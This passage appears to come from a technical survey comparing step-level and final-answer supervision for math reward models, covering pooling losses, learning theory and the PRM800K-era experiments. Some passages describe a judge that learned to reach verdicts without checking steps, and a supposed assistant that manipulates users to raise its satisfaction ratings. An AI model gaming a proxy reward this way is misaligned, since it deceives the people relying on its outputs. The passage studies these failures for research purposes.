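SWS(p) = w_1·p_1 + … + w_T·p_T, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / (exp(p_1/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)).

The constant α is the temperature. Prefixes with higher predictions get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The function approaches max pooling as α goes to zero and average pooling as α grows.

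The correct predictions for the four-step solution are 0, 0, 1, 1. At α = 1, exp(0) is 1 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the four exponentials add up to 7.44. Each sound prefix gets a weight of 0.13 and each flawed one 0.37, and the score is 0.73. At α = 0.2, exp(1/0.2) is 148.4, so the two flawed prefixes share almost all the weight and the score is 0.993.

| Predictions for the four prefixes | Max pooling | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
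|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.980 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solution is wrong, so training pushes the score towards 1. Unlike max pooling, the new function scores the correct predictions above those that flag only the last prefix, and the difference is much larger at the higher temperature. But it gives its highest score to predictions that flag every prefix, including the two sound ones, so something else has to stop the network from making those predictions.

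### When the true labels win

Correct solutions that contain the same sound prefixes discourage flagging them. Suppose the two-step opening above also begins some correct four-step solutions. At α = 1, flagging it lowers the loss on a wrong solution by 0.31 and raises the loss on a correct one by 1.31. Flagging therefore lowers the total loss only if the opening leads to wrong solutions more than about four times as often as to correct ones. At α = 0.2, the reduction is so small and the increase so large that the ratio would have to be about 750.

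Jia and colleagues turn this into a consistency theorem. They assume there is a constant M such that, for any set of sound prefixes, wrong solutions containing one of them are at most M times as common as correct solutions containing one. Then, if the temperature is low enough, only the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss, ignoring prefixes that never occur.

The paper calls the condition mild, but data on hard problems can easily violate it. A prefix includes its question, so if the training data contain only wrong solutions to a problem, that problem's correct opening steps never appear in a correct solution, and no finite M is large enough. GRPO also learns nothing from such a problem. A neural network can still generalize from similar steps in other problems, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

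The temperature is also a problem for the theory. The proof needs it to be below 1/2, and its formula puts the limit at about 0.24 for solutions of up to ten steps, but the main experiments used 1.0. They could still succeed because the proof gives only a sufficient condition, but the theorem doesn't explain why they did. Training at 1.0 can go wrong when an error comes late. In the worked example with GRPO, the third solution was sound until the last of its six steps. Perfect predictions for it would score 0.97 at α = 0.2 but only 0.35 at α = 1, so at the higher temperature training would still push hard to flag the five sound prefixes.

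Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues found that raising the temperature hurt performance on GSM8K, the easiest part of ProcessBench, and improved it on the two hardest parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, where errors are more common. A very low temperature also has a drawback, because nearly all of the correction goes to one prefix, much as with max pooling.

The theorem describes the minimum of the loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The team held the weights w_t fixed when computing each update so that an early wrong guess about where an error was would not reinforce itself. In a test with one model, this raised the average ProcessBench score from 62.5 to 64.3.

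### Results on final-answer labels and on clean labels

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues took 445,000 solutions from a public dataset, discarded the estimated step labels, and kept only whether each final answer was correct. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the exact first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at identifying solutions with no errors.

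| Base model | Softmax-weighted sum | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.6 | 30.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, the new method did slightly better than the next best method, which needs extra sampling to estimate where the first error is. The new method doesn't need that estimate, but its lead came from the easier problems, and it did worse than that competitor on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The absolute scores are also low. On Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model recognized 84.6% of the sound solutions but found the exact first error in only 11.3% of the flawed ones.

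In best-of-N sampling on 500 problems, with answers from three models, the method picked a correct answer 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next best reward model and 50.2% for a majority vote. Jia and colleagues combined step scores by multiplying them. Work on reinforcement learning has used the minimum for a similar purpose.

The method came much closer to full step supervision when the labels on whole solutions were clean. The team took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, replaced those marks with one label per solution for whether it contained an error, and trained Qwen3-4B on the new labels. The model scored 64.3 at the best temperature, nearly the same as a version trained on all the step labels. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and physics, the scores were 46.0 with whole-solution labels and 49.5 with step labels.

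This result is encouraging for training on coarse labels, because it suggests that using whole-solution labels instead of step labels loses little if the standard assumption holds. But the labels here recorded whether a solution contained any error, which is different from whether its final answer was right, and they came from people who had read the steps.

### Two cautions about the evidence

The method needs no step labels for training, but the team used some to choose the temperature. They tried 20 values between 0.1 and 2.0 and kept the one with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which also counts towards the reported average. Several competing methods had their cut-off scores tuned on the same data, so this probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The choice of temperature matters more to a developer with no step labels, because the best value was 1.0 in the main experiments,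 0.2 on the clean mathematical data and 0.03 on the 14 subjects, and there is no obvious way to find it from final-answer labels.

Flawed positives also call for caution because they break the standard assumption. In the worked example, the second solution had an error in step 2 that a later error cancelled. Its final answer is correct, so training would label all six prefixes as sound, although five contain an error. In such cases, the false labels come from solutions with correct answers, which looked fully labelled.

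Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in the clean dataset with flawed ones still labeled "correct". The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. That is reassuring about scattered mistakes, but Ding and colleagues found a higher share of flawed solutions, about 30%. Real flawed positives are also likely to share certain patterns, and systematic errors of that kind did the lasting damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

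### A judge that writes out its checks

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without a pooling function. The model is a language model that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, then labels each step and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but a developer can use them after training.

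Training uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As usual with GRPO, a verdict that is correct by luck also reinforces any wrong step labels in the same response. The method depends on the kind of averaging that Wen and colleagues analysed. It works if responses that check the steps accurately reach the right verdict more often than responses that don't.

Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2 and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 63.8 to 77.7. With prompting alone, the much larger GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Fan and colleagues also trained the implicit reward of Yuan and colleagues on the Instruct model. It scored 26.7 with the same 3,200 solutions and 41.5 with 197,000.

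The untrained models already scored above 60 on ProcessBench, so much of the judge's ability came before outcome training, which strengthened an existing habit of checking steps. Better mathematical ability alone does not explain the improvement, because training the Instruct model to solve problems instead lowered its ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 62.8. Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked the trained Instruct judge on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47, and in 38 of those it also explained the error accurately.

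Fan and colleagues explain when this should work with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what is already in R, the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the true verdict D before any reasoning, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain given the step labels. If both verdicts are equally likely before any reasoning (1 bit), the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine the verdict (0 bits), the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the step labels.

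The bound is weak because its right side can't exceed 1 bit, since the verdict is a yes or a no. Identifying the first error in a ten-step solution, or saying there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that consisted only of the correct verdict would satisfy the inequality, because knowing that a solution is wrong gives some information about its steps. The bound therefore can't rule out a judge that behaves like the collapsed max-pooling network.

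Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did drift that way. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model learned to reach verdicts without checking the steps properly. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. The team suggests stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

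The improvement depended on the written reasoning. When the Instruct model output labels directly, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning, and its verdicts got worse. However, the judge may write thousands of tokens about each solution, while the PRM of Jia and colleagues scores all the prefixes in one pass.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks. On AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the share of runs in which the model found the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the Thinking model and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct model. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail because it gathered too little evidence or never took a necessary action. Such a run may contain no wrong action, which would make it a positive bag without a positive instance.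 The standard assumption doesn't allow this.

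## Theory on whether whole-episode rewards need more data than step rewards

The consistency theorem for pooling describes what a reward model would learn with unlimited data. Reinforcement learning theorists have studied how much data whole-run labels need, and their results seem to conflict. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from a run's total reward needs at most polynomially more data than learning from each step's reward. Chen and colleagues (2025), a team that included Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, then described problems in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* where learning from the total reward needs exponentially more. Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon* that the outcome of a long solution carries almost no information about its first steps.

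With polynomial growth, doubling the number of steps might multiply the data by eight. With exponential growth, every few extra steps double it.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

In this theory, a run has H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token or step.

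Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of n runs and can't collect more. The data include the reward of every step under process supervision, but only the total R under outcome supervision. The proposed method searches a set of M candidate reward functions for the one that minimizes

the sum over runs of (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)².

This is the bag-level loss from learning from label proportions, with totals instead of averages. The method fits the function on half the runs and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any offline algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the result.

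Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let J_fit(π) be the total that the fitted rewards predict. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_fit(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √(C·log(M/δ)/n),

where C is a coverage coefficient. For a fixed level of error, n therefore has to grow in proportion to H³·C. Even with step rewards, the hardest problems need about C/ε² runs to get within ε of the best policy, so outcome labels cost at most a polynomial factor in H. Whether they really cost that much is an open question.

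### What coverage means

Coverage describes how well the data represent what a new policy would do. For each state and action, we compare the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action with the same probability under the policy that collected the data. C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. If C is 10, the new policy is at most ten times as likely as the data-collecting policy to reach any given state and take any given action there.

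Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. If the state records only the step number, the ratio for the first action is 1/0.5 at every step, so C is 2. The ratio for a whole run is 2^20, or about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that the ratio for single actions is enough to analyze outcome labels, although a straightforward analysis would use the ratio for whole runs.

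This is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel in the total. The proof works because different runs pass through the same states. Suppose two openings lead to one state and two endings leave it, giving four possible runs. If the fitted rewards get all four totals right, both openings must have the same error and both endings the opposite error. The errors then cancel in any run that combines one of these openings with one of these endings, even if a new policy produces it. The full proof extends this to totals that are only approximately right.

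By the same argument, the fitted rewards can be wrong at every step and still predict the value of every policy correctly. The theorem therefore guarantees only a good policy, not correct step labels.

Language models don't fit the example well. Their state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last state records every earlier choice, so the ratio for the last action equals the ratio for the whole run, which was a million in the example. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for token-by-token training and suggest robotics as a setting where their bound is more useful. The theorem still holds for text, and the worst-case data requirement with step rewards grows with the same C. But if both requirements are extremely large, comparing them doesn't help a developer choose which labels to collect.

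The coverage C stays small when the new policy stays close to the data. In best-of-N sampling from the model that wrote the training solutions, a solution can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so its probability rises at most N-fold. With N = 64, C is at most 64 for solutions of any length. Long reinforcement learning runs have no such built-in limit on C.

### Advantages and Q-functions as step rewards

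When developers score a step by the share of its sampled completions that reach the correct answer, they are estimating a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following some policy μ. The value V(s) is the expected reward when μ chooses the first action as well. The advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that a policy π's expected total advantage, measured relative to a policy μ, equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected true reward. Since J(μ) is a constant, the policy that collects the most advantage also earns the most true reward, however weak μ is. Maximizing the total of μ's Q-values does not guarantee this. Suppose an agent turns left or right, for no reward, then chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0 on the left and 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. If μ turns left and would choose the worse action on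 either side, the highest total Q-value is 0 + 1 = 1 on the left and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 on the right. An agent maximizing that total would turn right and earn a true reward of 2/3, when it could have earned 1 on the left.

| Turn, followed by the better action | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

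Adding Q-values across steps favours the right turn because it counts the reward available there twice, once at the turn and again at the final action. A policy trained on the Q-values earns 2/3 instead of 1. Within a single state, Q-values and advantages rank the actions identically, because the advantage subtracts the same V(s) from each action's Q-value.

Even an exact advantage doesn't show whether a step is good. Turning right is a mistake here, but it has an advantage of +1/2, while turning left has 0 because μ would miss the better outcome available there. The totals are correct only because the second step's advantage makes up the difference. Similarly, a sound step in a solution can get a low score if μ can't continue from it successfully. The advantage-based step rewards that some developers use have this limitation.

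### An exponential gap from two steps

Online learning, in which the agent chooses what to try next and learns from the results, doesn't by itself make outcome labels require much more data than step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an online algorithm that needs roughly C_cov·d·H³/ε² runs, where d measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn and C_cov, the coverability, is the smallest coverage coefficient that any dataset could achieve. This is within a factor of about H of the bound for a standard algorithm that uses step rewards.

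The exponential gap appears in what amounts to a guessing game. A secret vector v of length 1 lies in a space of d dimensions. The agent picks a vector a from a list of candidates that includes v. The dot product a·v is 1 for the right guess and at most 2/3 for every other candidate. The expected rewards of the two steps are

r_1 = [1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − 2/3)]/3 and r_2 = [1 − a·v]/3.

When they are added, the two plain a·v terms cancel:

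r_1 + r_2 = 2/3 + max(0, a·v − 2/3)/3.

The total is 2/3 for every wrong guess and 7/9 for the right one. With step rewards, the agent can tell how close each guess was, because r_2 falls steadily as a gets closer to v. The number of guesses needed therefore grows only as about d². With only the total, the agent can't tell which wrong guesses were closer, so it has to try the candidates one by one. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with d, and at d = 100 there can be more than 600 million.

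This is consistent with the offline theorem. No dataset can cover all the candidates well, so the coverage coefficient C is at least the number of candidates, and H³·C is exponentially large too. The gap also appears offline, since a fixed dataset of guesses in many directions would reveal v quickly with step rewards but not with totals. The offline theorem compares the hardest problems at a given level of coverage, but in the guessing game step rewards make full coverage unnecessary because r_2 is a linear function of v, an advantage that is lost when the rewards are added together.

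Step rewards in real tasks are unlikely to cancel so exactly. But checking the final answer has a similar effect, since a nearly correct answer and nonsense both get 0.

Online learning creates a separate risk for developers who fit a reward model first and then optimize against it. In another example from Chen, Jia and colleagues, the first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. An incorrect reward model assigns 0.00 to the first step, then 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. Its total for B matches the true total of 0.39. But it rates B higher than A, so an agent trained on it keeps taking B and never collects the data on A that would reveal the error. The loss is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind would never remove it. Their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together, favouring optimistic estimates.

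### How the signal from early steps fades

Emadi compares a long solution to a production line where only the finished product is tested. The state is the content of the solution so far, so different wordings of the same argument count as one state. Emadi considers two hypotheses, that step t is sound and that it contains an error. Δ² measures how much the distribution of states just after step t differs between them.

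Later steps blur this difference because solutions that were in different states can end up in the same one. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, the difference in final outcomes is at most

η^(H−t)·Δ².

Suppose a solution is either on track or off track and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. Then η is (1 − 2·0.05)² = 0.81, and after 20 steps only 1.5% of the difference remains.

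Telling the hypotheses apart takes on the order of 1/(η^(H−t)·Δ²) outcomes. Equivalently, n outcomes can evaluate only steps within about

ln(n·Δ²)/ln(1/η)

steps of the end, a distance that Emadi calls the critical horizon. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps.

Intermediate checks help because each step then only has to affect the next check, not the final answer. If every step has the same η, even spacing is best. With a critical horizon of 32 steps, a 100-step solution would need at least three checks, which is far fewer than one per step.

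Sampling more solutions to the same problem may help less than expected. If the outcomes of W samples have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth

W/(1 + (W − 1)·ρ)

independent samples, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 samples were worth about 2.2. That correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems, so the cap matters for averages over many problems. It doesn't apply to estimating the success rate from one fixed step. Completions sampled independently from the same text are independent, so 16 of them count as 16.

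The lower bound also covers only tests that use outcomes alone, so its scope is narrower than the critical horizon might suggest. A reward model reads the steps too, so it can learn from outcomes which late states lead to correct answers, then learn from the text which early states lead to those late ones. It can learn to recognize a sign error near the end of one solution and then detect the same kind of error at the start of another. Emadi's experiments on signal decay used simulated chains with a chosen η, so they confirm the formula but don't measure how quickly the signal fades in real solutions.

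### Ninety-nine correct steps out of a hundred

The offline theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Under the weakest-link rule, a proof is correct only if every step is correct, so its outcome is the product of the step verdicts, each 0 or 1. Emadi illustrates the difference with a 100-step solution in which each step is independently correct with probability 0.99. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

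In this example, raising the accuracy of each step improves both measures, so training on either one would push the model in the same direction. The measures conflict when a model can improve one only by worsening the other. A model that always gets 99 steps right and one wrong has an expected sum of 99, but it never produces a valid solution. A model that gets all 100 steps right half the time and only 80 right otherwise has a lower expected sum, 90, but it produces a valid solution half the time.

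The product is harder to optimize. At 95% accuracy per step, its gradient for a 100-step solution is about 0.6% of the gradient of the sum. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting weight to the product as accuracy improves.

Emadi also examined 50 GSM8K solutions and found eight with wrong answers even though an automatic check rated at least 80% of their steps correct. In six, it rated every step correct. The check tested whether the calculations were numerically consistent, so it missed mistakes in setting up the problem. These six cases suggest the step checker was weak, since they would also have passed if its verdicts had been multiplied together.

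### Which assumptions hold for language models

Developers train reward models on fixed datasets and run RLVR online, so the offline and online settings are both relevant. Coverage matters more than which setting is used. Emadi argues that the polynomial result doesn't apply to long solutions, because their coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon.

A simple example shows when that is true. Suppose errors are permanent and the model that wrote the data gets each of 100 steps right with probability p. A perfect policy always finishes without an error, while that model does so with probability p^100. The coverage coefficient is therefore 1/p^100, which is about 2.7 at 99% accuracy per step and about 38,000 at 90%.

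The signal from the first step depends on the same quantity. After a sound first step, the old model reaches a correct answer 37% of the time if its per-step accuracy is 99%, but only about 3 times in 100,000 if it is 90%. After an unsound first step, it never does. In this setting, outcome labels are informative about early steps if the old model already solves the problem fairly often. GRPO likewise needs at least some of the sampled solutions to be correct.

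The explanation doesn't work when later steps often repair errors. In one of Emadi's examples, a solution is on track, slightly wrong or fatally wrong, and at every step it has at least a 10% chance of moving to each of these states. After the first step, each state therefore occurs in at least a tenth of runs, so no policy can visit a state more than ten times as often as it appears in the data, whatever the horizon. The data cover the states well, but the signal from an early step still fades exponentially.

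The results are compatible even here because they answer different questions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie ask whether the learner can find a policy with a high expected reward, while Emadi asks whether the soundness of a particular step can be judged from outcomes. If later steps erase nearly all the effects of an early error, that error is very hard to detect from outcomes, but it also barely affects final-answer accuracy, so it matters only to someone who wants the steps themselves to be right. A weak signal is more worrying when it arises because the model usually fails at later steps, since the early step will matter once the model gets better at those.

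A developer can easily satisfy the assumption that outcomes are sums of step rewards, at least formally, by assigning the whole reward for a correct answer to the last step and zero to every other step. But these step rewards contain no information about the earlier steps, so the result is an outcome reward model. Taking logarithms would turn a product of step rewards into a sum, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and the theorem needs bounded rewards.

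Both polynomial results also assume that the candidate functions include the true reward, at least approximately. A large network can probably represent most rewards of interest, but that flexibility makes the bounds very loose. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could represent up to 2^(112 billion) functions, so log M alone could be about 78 billion. Reward models learn from far fewer labels than that, presumably because pretraining, which these bounds don't account for, already favours sensible functions.

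Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any advantage step labels show in experiments probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. That may be true, but their theorem assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting reward function and then a nearly optimal policy. GRPO does neither, so it may benefit from step labels even where an ideal learner would not.

These theorems cannot establish whether the reward measures what people want. If the reward is final-answer accuracy, a policy whose errors cancel out can be optimal, and more outcome data would not change that. The comparisons also assume that step labels are correct, at least on average, and ignore their cost. Human annotators make mistakes and charge for their time, so step labels could cost a developer more even if fewer solutions need labelling.

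## Experiments comparing human step labels with final-answer labels

The theorems don't show how much step labels help real models trained with imperfect algorithms. In 2022 and 2023, two teams paid people to label the steps of mathematical solutions and compared training on those labels with training on final answers. Both benchmarks have since become too easy for language models, but later work still uses the data and the methods.

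### Grade-school problems in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose whole-number answers a program can check.

The study measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its correctly answered problems where the solution has at least one wrong step. Annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten models.

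The most outcome-based method began with a prompt containing five worked examples. In each of several rounds, the model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the team trained it on those with the right answer. In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. This supervises every step without anyone labeling steps as right or wrong.

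Only the PRM used step labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 labels indicating whether the steps up to that point were correct.

| Training of the model | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
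| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

Without reward models, final-answer error was nearly the same for both methods, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Final-answer labels also required much less supervision, with one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a full solution. But training on them led to more flawed reasoning. For example, one of these models answered a problem about face masks correctly but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" in its solution.

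Models that learned only from final answers had a trace error of at least 12.4%. Trace error was 5.5% when an ORM supplied the reward and 3.8% when a PRM did. A model that trained on final answers after imitating human solutions also had a low trace error, 3.7%, when an ORM chose its solutions.

The table supports step labels less strongly than the paper's framing suggests. The cleanest comparison uses one model, trained on human solutions, and changes only the reward model that chooses among its outputs. Switching from the ORM to the PRM lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. Training on human solutions and using any learned reward model made a much bigger difference.

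The trace error rates are also uncertain. Two people rated each solution, and the low end of each range counts only solutions that both faulted, while the high end counts those that either did. At the low end, the model trained on final answers does slightly better than the one trained on ORM scores, 2.1% against 2.6%, which reverses the order of the headline results. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. When annotators located the first error for the PRM's training data, where many solutions had wrong answers, kappa was 0.915. People can usually find the mistake in a solution with a wrong answer, but they are much less consistent about whether a solution with a correct answer contains one.

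### Why an ORM's scores can match step labels

The ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the training labels apply one final-answer label to every step. Suppose a solution is sound for four steps and goes wrong at the fifth, so every step has the training label "incorrect". The ORM's prediction at step 2 can't account for the later mistake. If similar openings usually lead to right answers, the ORM will predict success, which matches the step label and contradicts the training label.

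That can't explain the result at the last step, where the ORM's input is the whole solution. The two labels differ there only when a solution has a flawed step but the right answer, and the ORM's predictions still agreed more with the step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer itself and check the solution against it. Choosing solutions with the ORM also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which suggests that its scores reflect the quality of the steps as well as the answer.

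They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, a bad process can produce a good measured outcome. Their example is an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Training an ORM on those ratings would not teach it to give manipulation a low score.

### PRM800K and harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the same question using competition problems from the MATH dataset and far more labels. They kept the solution-writing model fixed, trained only reward models, and tested these with best-of-N sampling.

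Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them "convincing" failures, which are solutions with a wrong final answer that the current PRM scored highly. Each of these exposes a mistake by the PRM, so labelling it is more informative than labelling an obvious failure. The team estimates that this kind of selection makes step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Because of the selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions are correct, although 73% of the labelled steps are.

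The team tested on 500 held-out problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more solutions, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly.

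The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen in pretraining, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The ORM did worse than a majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the competition-mathematics questions.

These results can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM, whose training solutions were selected to include convincing failures.

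### Separating error location from flawed positives

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the reward models in each comparison trained on the same solutions and differed only in which of three kinds of label they used. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM labelled the solutions. The small model that generated solutions and the new reward models were built on base models pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4.

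The four six-step solutions from the earlier GRPO example show how the labels differ, if the large PRM makes no mistakes.

| Solution | Step labels | Whole-solution label from the large PRM | Final-answer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: all steps sound | Six correct | Correct | Correct |
| Second: errors in steps 2 and 5 cancel | One correct, then one wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Third: error in step 6 | Five correct, then one wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
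| Fourth: every step wrong | One wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The step labels stop at the first error, so they add nothing to the large PRM's whole-solution label for the first solution. For the other three, only the step labels show where the error is. If a reward model trained on step labels outperforms one trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels, the difference measures the value of locating the error.

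The large PRM's whole-solution labels differ from the final-answer labels only for the second solution, a flawed positive. Any difference between reward models trained on the two kinds of label therefore measures the harm from labelling flawed positives as correct.

The team varied the training data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and had each reward model choose among 500 solutions. At every size, step labels gave clearly better results than final-answer labels or the large PRM's whole-solution labels, and the whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than the final-answer labels. The test graded only final answers, so it didn't measure any effect on reasoning, but it showed that labeling solutions with flawed reasoning as correct made the reward models worse at finding right answers.

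Lightman and colleagues argue that locating errors helps because it makes credit assignment easier. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so the label "wrong" conveys little. If 95% of solutions are wrong, a correct-or-wrong label carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, and the location of the first error can carry far more.

The measured benefit of locating errors probably also reflects a difference in how the two kinds of reward model used their labels. The ORM copied one label onto every token and took the score at the last token, while the PRM multiplied its step scores. Jia and colleagues later trained a PRM on whole-solution labels with a pooling function, and it found first errors nearly as well as one trained on step labels. Finding first errors is a different test from best-of-N, but the result suggests that some of the ORM's disadvantage comes from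 copying the label, and that a better training loss could remove that part.

The comparison between the two kinds of whole-solution label has a different weakness. The large PRM marked a step as wrong whenever it gave a negative label more than a 20% chance, so it must have rejected some sound solutions and accepted some bad ones. Its labels still worked better than exact checks of the final answer, so flawed positives may do more harm than the experiment shows.

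### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues (2022) found similar final-answer error with either kind of supervision, whereas Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. Some of the conflict comes from the 2022 study's headline error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, which compare training on final answers with imitating human solutions. Neither of those models used step labels. When the 2022 study did compare a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM), the PRM was slightly ahead. The largest effect in the 2022 study was on trace error, which the 2023 study did not measure.

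The 2022 PRM learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, while the 2023 one learned from 75,000. The 2022 ORM had 96 solutions for each of 7,118 problems, or about 680,000. The 2022 team also started their PRM from the ORM's parameters because they had so few step labels, which would tend to make the two models score alike. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their own results, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better than outcome supervision as the step-labelled data grow.

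Difficulty probably matters too. On GSM8K, a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, so answer labels are close to step labels. On MATH, more solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues concede that MATH may overstate the problem. But their PRM also beat the ORM on the easiest fifth of MATH problems, so difficulty can't be the full explanation. The number of candidates may account for some of the rest, since the 2022 team chose among 96 solutions and the PRM's lead in 2023 grew as the number rose towards 1,860. No experiment has varied all of these factors one at a time, but the amount of data has the most direct support because the 2023 team did vary it.

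### Newer tests in mathematics

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained an ORM and a PRM with the same base model, solutions and training code, but used automatic step labels rather than human ones. When the reward models were used to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was 54.6% for the PRM and 49.2% for the ORM. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 47.6% for the PRM and 45.6% for the ORM.

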